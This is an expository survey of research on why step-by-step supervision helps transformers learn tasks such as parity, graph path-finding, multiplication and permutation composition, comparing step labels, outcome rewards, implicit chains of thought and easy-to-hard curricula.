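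When the learner has to explore, outcome rewards can require exponentially more data than step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own attempts. They found that outcome rewards require only a polynomial factor more data when a few distributions of states and actions cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also constructed two-step problems with a d-dimensional reward function in which a learner needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, up to logarithmic factors, and exponentially many in d with only total rewards.

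If the learner sees only the totals, these problems are as hard as finding a hidden direction when the reward is flat except for actions close to it. In many dimensions, almost every attempt misses that region and gives the learner almost no information. Unlimited computing time between attempts would not make up for this lack of information.

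## Does any correct chain of steps help?

A chain can be correct at every step and still leave the task as hard as before. For subset parity, a model could correctly copy the input bits and then write the answer, but writing the answer would still require solving the original problem. Other correct chains fail for less obvious reasons.

### How much of the input a step depends on

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure, called globality, of how hard a task is for a transformer to learn from random initial parameters. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a noticeable hint about the answer to a learner that also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. A hint is noticeable if its mutual information (a standard measure of dependence) with the answer shrinks no faster than a fixed power of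 1/n as the input length n grows.

Subset parity with k hidden bits has globality k if k is at most half the number of input bits, because any k − 1 bits are independent of the answer. The parity of all the bits has low globality because the number of ones determines it. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some ordinary transformer can learn the full parity.

The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n vertices and specifies two of them, and the model must predict whether a path connects the two. The graph is equally likely to be a single cycle with the specified vertices at opposite points or two cycles of length n with one specified vertex in each. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, when the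 graph has only 14 edges.

Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat trivial guessing exactly when the globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved that high globality prevents learning for one variant of the cycle task, in which the graph has either one long cycle or three short ones. The graph's vertices form levels of three, and the edges connect each level to the next in a random order, so the answer depends on the composition of n orderings. As with parity, the gradient contains almost no information about the target, because rearranging the input produces many nearly uncorrelated targets.

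The proof still holds if the model writes its own chain of steps before answering, as long as training evaluates only the answer. The extra tokens provide memory and computing time, but the training signal contains almost no information about how to use them.

When steps are labeled, learnability depends on the globality of each step given the earlier ones. Each step of a running parity has globality 2, since it uses the previous value and one new bit. A transformer trained on such chains learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits. For the cycle task, the chain can follow the edges from the first vertex in the question until it reaches the second vertex or returns to the start. Suppose the edges are a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t and x→q, and the question is whether a path leads from a to t. The chain is a, x, q, a, so the answer is no. Each step has globality 3, and transformers learn the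 task easily from these chains.

Low globality only means that a model can start to learn, and it may learn the wrong rule first. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer reached about 80% accuracy without tracing paths. It mostly checked whether the first vertex had an outgoing edge and the second an incoming one, a rule that is right about 82% of the time. On graphs made of cycles, where this rule is useless, the transformer's accuracy was 50%.

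### Chains that work only at the trained length

A model trained on the path-following chain can also fail when paths are longer than those in its training data. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 vertices in which the path took 6 steps. It was perfect on graphs of this kind but failed on graphs of the same size in which the path took 12 steps, because it had learned a chain of a particular length instead of a step that it could repeat.

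To fix this, they changed what the model could see. In an inductive scratchpad, the model generates each step from only the question and the previous step, and the position numbers restart every time. The seventh step then looks the same to the model as the second. The contents of the chain barely change, but the model now handles the longer paths:

| Chain for the cycle task | Can the model learn the task? | Does it handle 12 steps after training on 6? |
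|---|---|---|
| Model's own, with no step labels | no (proved for the variant with three cycles) | not applicable |
| Path-following, all earlier steps visible | yes | no |
| Path-following, only the previous step visible | yes | yes |

The same format let a model trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle about 50 bits. For addition, models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. Another version generalized from 4 digits to 26, but needed a less natural input format with random characters before each number.

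### Correct chains from different sources

The theory usually assumes that one teacher writes all the chains, but real collections of worked solutions are more varied. MathInstruct, a training set of mathematical problems, combines 13 smaller sets, some with explanations in words and others with executable programs. Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied sources that always reach the same correct answer through different correct steps. A learner could learn efficiently if all the chains came from any one of these sources.

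A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each input encodes a number v from 0 to 7, which only someone with a secret key can read. The answer is 1 if v is 2, 3, 6 or 7. Source A checks whether v is 2 or 3, then whether it is 6 or 7, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. Source B checks that v is not 0 or 1, then that it is not 4 or 5, and answers 1 if both checks succeed. Their chains are:

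| v | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Now suppose A writes the chains for inputs whose answer is 0, and B writes the chains for inputs whose answer is 1. The learner sees only the chains 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. It could have written these itself from the answers, so the steps give it no new information. Knowing which source wrote each chain doesn't help either, because that also follows from the answer.

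In their first theorem, Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to Oded Regev's encryption scheme, in which decryption also depends on which interval a secret number falls into. An efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing would break the encryption. Two sources are therefore enough to remove the computational benefit of chains, even for repeated linear thresholds, which are easy to learn from a single source.

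This requires that the source handling each input be hard to predict. If the learner could tell which source would have handled a new input, it could train a separate model for each source and use the right one. When it can't tell, it can still run all the models and offer several candidate chains. With κ sources, Joshi and colleagues proved that an efficient learner can produce κ chains per input, one of which is almost always exactly the chain the responsible source would have written. This guarantee is weak in the hard cases. In the example, the learner can meet it by offering 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 for every input.

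The second theorem covers a mixture in which each chain's source is chosen at random, independently of the input, and the learner doesn't know which source wrote it. Suppose source C makes the same two checks as A in the opposite order. If v is 2 or 3, A writes 1, 0, 1 and C writes 0, 1, 1. If v is 6 or 7, A writes 0, 1, 1 and C writes 1, 0, 1. An equal mixture of A and C therefore has the same distribution of chains for all four values, so again the learner could have produced it from the answers.

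The full proof uses many intervals and one source for each starting point in the list of checks, so the number of sources grows with the problem. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two sources would be enough to make learning hard. No polynomial number of these mixed chains makes efficient learning possible, even if the learner sees every source's chain for every input, in random order. But if the chains were sorted by source, a modest number from any one source would be enough to learn efficiently. Filtering training data for a consistent style can therefore matter even when all of it is correct.

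The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose which inputs receive chains. In Joshi and colleagues' algorithm, the learner starts with a set of inputs and answers, selects a small batch, and gets chains for the whole batch from one source. An adversary may choose a different source for each batch, even after seeing its inputs. But that source has to write a chain for every input in the batch, so it can't write them only for inputs on which its steps reveal nothing.

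The learner fits a rule to each batch of chains and keeps the rule if its error is at most 25% on the current weighting of the examples. Like Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for semiautomata, it uses boosting to choose later batches and combine the rules. A round of boosting may take several batches if the first rules are not accurate enough. The number of chains in a batch does not depend on the target error. A lower error requires more answers, but the number of rounds grows slowly, from 80 for 10,000 answers to 117 for a million.

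### Parity with the steps in any order

Mixing sources is much less harmful for parity. A running parity can add the k hidden bits in any of k! orders, and each order is a correct source. In the eight-bit example, the order 2, 3, 5, 8 gives the chain 1, 1, 0, 1, while the order 3, 5, 8, 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Starting from 0, both chains change value three times, because three of the hidden bits are ones.

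The order doesn't affect this count, and only the hidden bits correlate with it, so a learner can find them by counting the changes in each chain and checking which input bits correlate with the count. Joshi and colleagues proved that this works even if an adversary chooses a new order for every example and each step has some chance of being wrong, with errors carried forward. If that chance is 1% and there are 50 hidden bits, about 32% of the final answers are wrong, but the learner still finds the hidden bits efficiently.

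Mixed orders require more data. For a fixed error rate per step, the algorithm needs on the order of k log d chains, compared with log d when all chains use the same order. Most of the increase is unavoidable, because even without errors, randomly ordered chains reveal only the number of ones among the hidden bits.

Joshi and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on error-free chains with 100 input bits, of which 50, 75 or 90 were hidden. The transformers learned the task even when every chain used a random order. The number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to k, whereas with a fixed order it hardly depended on k. Unlike the chains in the encryption example, the parity chains have something informative in common that a learner can find without knowing the source.

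### Labels that a shortcut can satisfy

Even chains from a single source can fail if the model can predict most of the steps without learning the hard part. The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is a simple example. Its graph has several arms of equal length that start from a shared vertex. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the shared vertex and the last vertex of one arm, and has to write out that arm from start to end.

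Suppose the arms are 7–3–9–4 and 7–5–1–8 and the target is 8, so the correct chain is 7, 5, 1, 8. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the 5 before it predicts the 1, so it can find the 1 by looking up a single edge. It can find the 8 the same way. Only the 5 requires the model to trace the arm back from the target. Most of the labels therefore reinforce the lookup, and the trained model chooses an arm at random.

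Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced this failure with eight-layer transformers trained on 100 million examples. They failed even on graphs with nine vertices. Several changes to the training made small graphs learnable:

- Hiding or replacing some of the earlier vertices in the chain, so that the model has to follow several edges to predict a later one.
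- Training the model at each step to rank all the remaining vertices of the arm in order, instead of predicting only the next one.
- Training on arms with side branches, where the chain sometimes jumps between vertices that no edge connects.
- Choosing the target from anywhere along the arm, so that some examples require only a short search.

The last change leaves the shortcut fully available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they all add labels that require part of the search. Training on arms of different lengths has the same effect.

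Adding more correct steps was not enough by itself. In one experiment, the chain listed each arm's opening vertex with its final vertex, in sorted order, before the answer. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The models learned which vertices belonged in the list and how to sort them, but not how to pair them. Each pairing still required the model to trace a whole arm in a single step. Writing the arm backward from the target before the answer made the task trivial, because each step was then a single lookup.

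Path-star also shows why low globality is not enough for learning. A model that picks any neighbour of the start already does better than guessing among all the vertices, so even the hard step has low globality, but training then gets stuck at that accuracy.

None of the changes worked on larger graphs, even though the largest had only five arms or 15 vertices per arm. Frydenlund also leaves open why the search is so hard to learn from one label per chain. The experiments support the idea that models need labels for parts of the search, but they don't show that such labels would be enough at scale.

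### When small errors grow

When a model continues from its own steps, a chain can magnify small errors. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain as a series of questions that the model answers. A rule produces each question from the earlier questions and answers. For example, the questions for calculating 7 × 26 are 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42.

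The average error of the final answer is provably at most the sum of two terms. One term, the oracle-trajectory risk, is the model's error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct. Chains help by making this term small. For example, a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition has never seen 7 × 26, but the chain breaks it into questions of those three kinds.

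The trajectory-mismatch risk measures how much the final answer changes because the model's own answers led to a different last question. If the model answers 15 to 7 × 2, the next question becomes 10 × 15 and the last becomes 150 + 42. The model correctly answers 192 to that last question, but the result is 10 too high because multiplying by 10 also multiplied the original error of 1.

How fast errors grow depends on two numbers. The first, φ, is the largest factor by which a change in a question can change the model's answer. The second, δ, limits how strongly changes in the earlier questions and answers can affect the next question. If each answer is off by at most e and there are K questions, then in the simplest case the mismatch is at most a constant times

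e × (1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2))

The sum in brackets stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially, depending on whether φδ is below, equal to or above 1:

| φδ | 11 questions | 21 questions | 41 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 6,649 | about 22 million |

This formula applies when φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1. Otherwise the mismatch can grow exponentially even if φδ is below 1, because a new question can depend directly on earlier questions as well as on the model's answers. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.2, for example, the worst-case mismatch eventually grows by 20% per question.

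Zhang and colleagues constructed examples that reach these limits, so the limits can't be tightened without further assumptions. They also showed that no general limit on the damage exists if φ or δ is unbounded, or if the loss can jump after a tiny change in the answer. The final answer can then be as wrong as the loss allows, even when the model is almost exactly right on every individual question.

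The result is most useful for numerical steps, where an answer can be slightly wrong. For steps that are simply right or wrong, as in parity, e is 1 if the model would get even one question wrong, and the bound gives no information. Wies and colleagues' sum of step error rates is more informative there, because it measures how often a chain goes wrong rather than by how much. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the rule that produces the questions is given, whereas a language model usually has to learn which question to ask next.

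### What a useful chain needs

A chain of steps helps only if it breaks up the hard part of the task, because adding true statements around a hard step doesn't make that step easier. Each step should depend on a few values that are already available at that point, which is why the path-star chain works backward but not forward. A shortcut does no harm if following it solves the task, but it does if it leaves out an essential step.

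The chains in the training data should all follow one method or differ in ways the model can recognize or average out. If the model has to solve longer problems than it trained on, its steps should also be repeatable and should not magnify earlier errors. These requirements can conflict, because splitting a step makes it easier to learn but adds another place where the model can go wrong.

Checking whether each step is correct would not reveal any of this, because the training chains for the path-star task and those from sources A and B contain no mistakes.

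## Do the gaps appear when transformers are trained?

For parity, step labels already make a large difference at 16 input bits. Besides training transformers on final answers alone, Wies and colleagues trained the same architecture, which is the size of BERT-base, a standard language model from 2018, on the tree of pairwise parities. At test time, these models had to write the whole chain themselves. This is how many updates each kind of training took before accuracy on new inputs passed 60%:

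| Input bits | With step labels | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 32 | 1,480 | no learning after more than 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | no learning after 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,330 | no learning after 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,160 | no learning after 100,000 |

The 60% threshold hardly matters, because accuracy rose above 95% soon after passing it. With step labels, the number of updates grew by a factor of about 4 when the input doubled from 8 to 16 bits, and by a factor of about 12 when it doubled from 128 to 256. Without step labels, the number of updates grew by a factor of 7 when the input went from just 16 to 18 bits.

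From 64 bits upward, the evidence that models fail without step labels covers only 100,000 updates. At 256 bits, that is too few to show any difference, because the model with step labels was also still at chance accuracy. It had processed about 23 million examples by the time it began to learn, whereas Kim and Suzuki's theorem requires slightly more than d², which is 65,536 for d = 256. Their theorem leaves out constant factors, and their network can compute pairwise parities from the start, while this transformer had to learn them.

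### Slow learning on parity

Wen and colleagues counted training examples instead of updates. They trained small transformers with one to four layers on 30-bit inputs with one to four hidden bits, using fresh examples for every update. Training stopped when the model was perfect on a validation set or had trained on 10 million examples. The number of examples grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits when the models trained without chains, but roughly linearly when they trained with chains that add one hidden bit at a time.

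The difference was larger for a one-layer transformer on 100-bit inputs. Without chains, it ran out of examples before learning the parity once there were 4 hidden bits. With chains, it learned every parity tested, from 20 hidden bits up to all 100. When it was trained on 40-bit inputs with 20 hidden bits, each token of the chain attended mainly to the hidden bit it had to add, which matched the proof.

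A model that runs out of new examples can still learn the task by repeating old ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models without chains on 20-bit inputs with 6 hidden bits, going through 10,000 examples 1,000 times. Nearly all the architectures reached perfect accuracy on new inputs, although the examples covered only about 1% of the possible inputs. With chains, 5 passes were enough, so step labels made learning about 200 times faster in this experiment but weren't essential.

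More data could even hurt. A four-layer transformer learned this parity from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. This may be because larger training sets leave smaller accidental correlations for a learner to exploit, which is also the reasoning behind Kim and Suzuki's impossibility theorem.

The loss stayed flat for a long time even in the successful run, so the loss curve alone could not show whether a run was learning slowly or failing, but the attention patterns could. In the successful run, each attention head gradually concentrated on fewer positions during the plateau, and accuracy jumped once all of them had done so. In the failed run, attention remained spread out.

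Wen and colleagues then applied the same measure to Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The model's attention was more concentrated when the text included a worked solution than when the answer directly followed the problem. This is consistent with each step in a real solution depending on only a few earlier tokens, but it doesn't show that the steps make such problems easier to learn.

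### Addition and running programs

The best-known early experiment used addition, which has no hidden set of positions to find. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

In one experiment, pretrained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models learned to add when they wrote the intermediate calculations in a scratchpad, while models without one failed at every size. For eight-digit addition, Wies and colleagues give accuracies of more than 99% with the intermediate calculations and about 35% without. On sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the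 models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

The benefit was smaller on less uniform tasks. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to evaluate polynomials, it was 51% accurate with a scratchpad and 32% accurate without one. A 137-billion-parameter model predicting the output of short artificial Python programs scored 42% when it wrote out each executed line with the values of the variables, and 20% when it gave only the output.

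On programs written by people, the result reversed, and direct prediction did better. Trained on only 374 programming tasks, the model got 10% right when it predicted outputs directly and 5% when it wrote out the execution first. Both results are poor, but they show that step labels don't always help when there are very few examples. Adding programs that the model had generated improved the results with written steps and made direct prediction worse.

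### Multiplication and the removal of written steps

In these experiments, a model that learned from steps also had to write them at test time. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to answer without writing the steps. A model first learns from complete chains. Training then removes a set number of tokens from the beginning of every chain with each pass through the data, until the model has to give the answer immediately.

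For 12 × 34, the full chain contains the partial products 48 and 360. Training removes tokens from the left, so the model must first work without the 48 and then without either product. In tests on seven-digit numbers, removing 8 tokens from the left per pass through the data worked better than removing 16 or removing tokens from the end of the chain.

Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with 117 million parameters, and 808,000 training examples for each length. These are the shares of products that the model got exactly right:

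| Digits in each number | Steps in training and at test time | Answers only | Steps removed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The model in the last column gives its answer directly, as does the model trained on answers alone. Both have the same architecture, so a lack of layers does not explain why the answer-only model failed at these lengths.

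GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached 95% on five-digit multiplication through gradual removal, but only 10% with an earlier method. In that method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a student model learned to imitate the internal states of a teacher that wrote its steps. The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96% this way, and the paper suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. Because GPT-2 Small later succeeded without more layers, the training method is a better explanation for its earlier failure than its depth.

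GPT-2 Small could not internalize the whole chain of steps for multiplying 11-digit numbers. When it internalized part of the chain, it got more than 70% of the products right and ran four times as fast as it did with the full chain.

The gap also shrinks in larger models. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic that answered without writing out steps. On five-digit multiplication, the version with 100 million parameters got 56% right and the version with 2 billion got 90%. GPT-2 Small, which is similar in size to the smaller version, got only 1%, so differences in training must matter too.

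### What the successful network computes

To find out what answer-only training misses, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared small networks that had learned four-digit multiplication with networks that had not. They trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 examples:

| Training | Layers | Products exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | about 1% |
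| Answers only | 12 | about 1% |
| Steps shown, then gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus running totals as an extra target | 2 | 99% |

The running totals are the column sums of long multiplication, including carries. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The totals 8, 10 and 4 give 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on up to four products in its own column and, through the carry, on every column to its right.

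The network trained with disappearing steps handled this in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head focused on one pair of digits, usually one from each number, and the network stored information about their product at that position. In the second layer, the heads collected the stored products needed for the current digit. This attention pattern looks like a shallow tree. Bai and colleagues could also read the running total from the network's internal state with a simple linear formula, but this method worked much less well on the network trained on answers alone.

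The answer-only network got about 81% of individual digits right, because it learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly and the third-lowest later. It never learned the four in between. This failure differs from the one on parity, where a partly correct rule scores no better than chance. On multiplication, the network had partial success to build on but still got stuck. No proof in learning theory shows that this must happen.

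Training the network to predict running totals worked almost as well as training it with disappearing steps. During training, Bai and colleagues attached a small output to the second layer and penalized errors in its prediction of each column's total. They describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought, and the network never produced a written chain. However, the totals are correct intermediate results, so this is still step supervision, applied to the network's internal state instead of its text.

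Their claim that larger models don't help is too broad. They base it on a 12-layer network, but they also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on the same task. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small got 29% after general pretraining and with ten times as many examples. Answer-only training on multiplication therefore seems very inefficient for small models, but not impossible.

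*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the format. Writing the numbers in a line separates digits that need to interact. If the digits form a two-dimensional grid instead, as in long multiplication, each calculation needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. However, the grid supplies part of the solution, because it brings together the pairs of digits that Bai and colleagues' network had to find through attention. Designing the grid takes the same knowledge of the algorithm as writing out the intermediate steps.

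### Does a model have to write its steps at test time?

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that, for parity, a transformer with one layer for each level of the tree can learn to compute the intermediate values internally. In the first stage of training, the network sees every value in the tree. Each later stage replaces the values on one more level with zeros, and another layer learns to compute the missing values.

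The paper also tested this on 30-bit inputs with 16 hidden bits, using four layers and 500 updates per stage. The loss jumped each time a level was removed, then fell quickly. After 2,000 updates, the network answered every test input correctly with no intermediate values in its input or output. In each layer, attention concentrated on the two values that each pairwise parity combines.

The network therefore still carries out the steps, but inside its layers. For 16 hidden bits, a written chain needs 15 tokens, produced one after another. The network computes eight parities at once in its first layer, then four, two and one in the next three layers. This saves time but requires a deeper network, with ten layers for 1,024 hidden bits.

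The design fixed in advance which layer computes which level of the tree, and training adjusted only the attention scores. The model still had to learn the hidden positions. A language model's reasoning chains aren't sorted into levels, so using this schedule on them would require another rule for deciding which steps to remove together.

For other tasks, a network of fixed depth may need the chain however it is trained. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied a kind of k-fold composition. An icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces, has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. The model receives a list of these rotations and has to name the single rotation that has the same effect as the whole list. The chain records the combined rotation so far after each item.

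A transformer does only a limited amount of sequential computation before it produces a token, however long its input is. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that constant-depth circuits cannot solve everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can do noticeably better than guessing on long lists of rotations. Parity is different because constant-depth circuits with gates that take a majority vote can compute it.

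He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on lists of up to 128 rotations. With chains, the models were always right. When filler or random tokens replaced the chain at test time, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

They also trained models without chains but gave them the correct combined rotation as a label at every input position. These models had all the step labels and simply could not feed their results back in as text. The longest list they could follow depended on depth:

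| Layers | Rotations tracked correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

A lack of training signal does not explain these limits. But the length of list the networks could track roughly quadrupled each time their depth doubled, so a deep network could handle fairly long lists without writing out intermediate steps.

In some of these experiments, a single pass has enough depth to solve the task, but training doesn't find the solution. He and colleagues tried another set of 60 operations, for which constant-depth circuits exist. Without a chain, the models were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128. They learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the operations and guessed the rest.

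The same is probably true of their experiment with shorter chains. When the chain recorded only every k-th combined rotation, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. For small k, insufficient depth can't be the cause, because four-layer models trained with a label at every position could combine about 30 rotations in one pass. Shorter chains provide fewer labels as well as fewer steps in which to compute.

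### Pretrained models without their chains

On ordinary maths problems, removing the steps during training preserves only part of their benefit. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on GSM8K:

| Model | Steps in training and at test time | Answers only | Steps removed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% |
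| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Phi-3 kept almost none of the gain from training on the intermediate steps once it could no longer write them, while the two GPT-2 models kept well over half. Larger models were therefore not consistently better at working without the written steps.

He and colleagues tested models that had already learned to reason in text. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, replacing the chain of reasoning with filler reduced the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences made almost no difference, probably because the models could still find the one that stated the answer.

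These results show that the models depend on their written reasoning, but not that the problems require it. On the rotation task, the Qwen3 language models scored at most 3% without a chain, even when the list had only four items. They did equally badly on the operations that constant-depth circuits can handle. Their training had taught them to solve such problems in text, and we can't tell from these tests whether different training could have taught them to solve the problems within their layers instead.

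### Rewards for steps and for answers

All these experiments trained models to imitate or predict correct steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote five solutions, and reinforcement learning then favoured those with higher rewards.

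The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures of step and outcome rewards:

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
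| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Before training, the model scored 33.1% when it answered without written reasoning. Outcome rewards alone were therefore enough for substantial progress, unlike in the parity theorems, and step rewards added another ten percentage points. The choice of the 1,319 test questions is unlikely to explain a difference this large. However, Palandye and colleagues report only one accuracy for each reward, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. This uncertainty matters most for the 10% mixture, which did worse than outcome rewards alone. The researchers suggest that the two signals conflicted, but one unlucky run could also explain the result.

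Better answers did not come with better reasoning. In a sample of chains, 22% of those from the step-rewarded model were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model and 56% before training. The step-rewarded chains also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by about 6.5 steps on average. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the steps as more valid and the chains as closer to the reference length. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps produced the highest share of sound chains, 60%. All these percentages are rough because the sample covered only 45 questions.

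The step reward may have caused some of these problems. It rewarded calculations that matched ones in the reference solution, whether or not they followed from the steps before them. A model could therefore get credit for the right calculations in an incoherent order, and almost none for a valid solution that used another method.

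## Can easier examples replace step labels?

An intermediate result of a hard problem is often the final answer to an easier one. Rivest and Sloan's lessons relied on this. The learner never saw the intermediate values of a hard example, but earlier lessons had taught it the rules that produce them. Examples of varying difficulty can be ordered from easy to hard, as a curriculum, or presented together, as mixed-difficulty data.

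### Composing given and hidden permutations

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that such examples can remove an exponential barrier. Their task is a k-fold composition of permutations, which are reorderings of N elements. It alternates k hidden permutations π₁, …, πₖ, which stay the same throughout training, with k given permutations σ₁, …, σₖ, which change with every input. The input also contains a starting element x, and the answer is

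σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

The task imitates questions that combine stated facts with background knowledge. Suppose a reader learns that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and has to work out when John plays. The reader also needs to know that quarterbacks play football.

Here is a case with four elements and k = 2. Each row lists where a permutation sends the elements 1 to 4:

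| Permutation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| σ₁ (given) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| σ₂ (given) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Starting from 2, π₁ gives 1, σ₁ gives 2, π₂ gives 3 and σ₂ gives 4. The learner is given only the rows for σ₁ and σ₂, the start and the answer. It can infer from σ₂ that π₂ produced 3, but not which element π₂ received. All four possible values of π₁(2) fit the example, and each requires a different entry of π₂ to be 3.

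A 1-fold example stops after the first pair, with the answer 2. That value is at position 1 of σ₁, so π₁(2) must be 1. So one easy example reveals one hidden entry exactly.

If every example has the full length, a statistical query learner needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of N^(−Ω(k)) or finer, where Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. An average over n examples is accurate to about 1/√n, so reaching that tolerance takes exponentially many examples in k. Yet roughly kN examples, up to logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. As with parity, the obstacle is computational, and the bound doesn't rule out a better algorithm that uses individual examples.

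The proof relies on a large collection of hidden sequences whose answers are nearly uncorrelated. A direct calculation shows why long compositions have this property. Take five elements and a guess that gets two of the five entries right in every hidden permutation. Its advantage over chance shrinks by a factor of four with each additional pair:

| Pairs composed | How often the guess gives the right answer |
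|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 20.3% |
| 8 | 20.001% |
| 16 | 20.00000002% |

Random guessing scores 20%. A partly correct guess can score twice that on 1-fold examples, but on 16-fold examples a learner can't tell it from a useless one.

### One layer at a time

The curriculum of Wang and colleagues uses examples of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k, where k is a power of two. A short example may start at any of the k pairs, and a segment that runs past the last pair continues with the first. The learner is a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers, and each stage of training teaches one of them:

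1. The first layer learns the hidden permutations from 1-fold examples. When an example starts from element j of pair i, the answer always sits at position πᵢ(j) of the given permutation σᵢ. In the other given permutations it sits at random positions. Averaging over examples therefore strengthens attention to the right position and cancels the rest.
2. The second layer learns to join two neighbouring results. If the first pair turned element 2 into r, the layer looks up what the second pair does to r.
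3. The third layer joins two results of length 2, the fourth joins two of length 4, and so on. Sixteen pairs need five layers.

Only the first stage provides information about the hidden permutations. The later stages train the network to combine what it has already learned, a skill that doesn't depend on what the hidden permutations are.

Theorem 3 guarantees that this curriculum works with on the order of k⁴N⁶ inputs per stage, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 16 and N = 5 that is about a billion inputs, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of inputs grows with k and N than for choosing how many to use in practice.

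Theorem 4 gives the same guarantee for training on a mixture of all the lengths, without a schedule. Before a layer has learned where to attend, it averages over all positions, and its output contains nothing the layers above can use, so their gradients are close to zero. The first update trains the first layer, the second update trains the second, and the network learns the lengths in order even though the data mix them.

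On average, training on the mixture of lengths amounts to training on the answers for every length on each input. The answers for shorter lengths are intermediate results of the longer problem, so the mixture effectively supplies step labels, but nobody has to label several steps of the same example.

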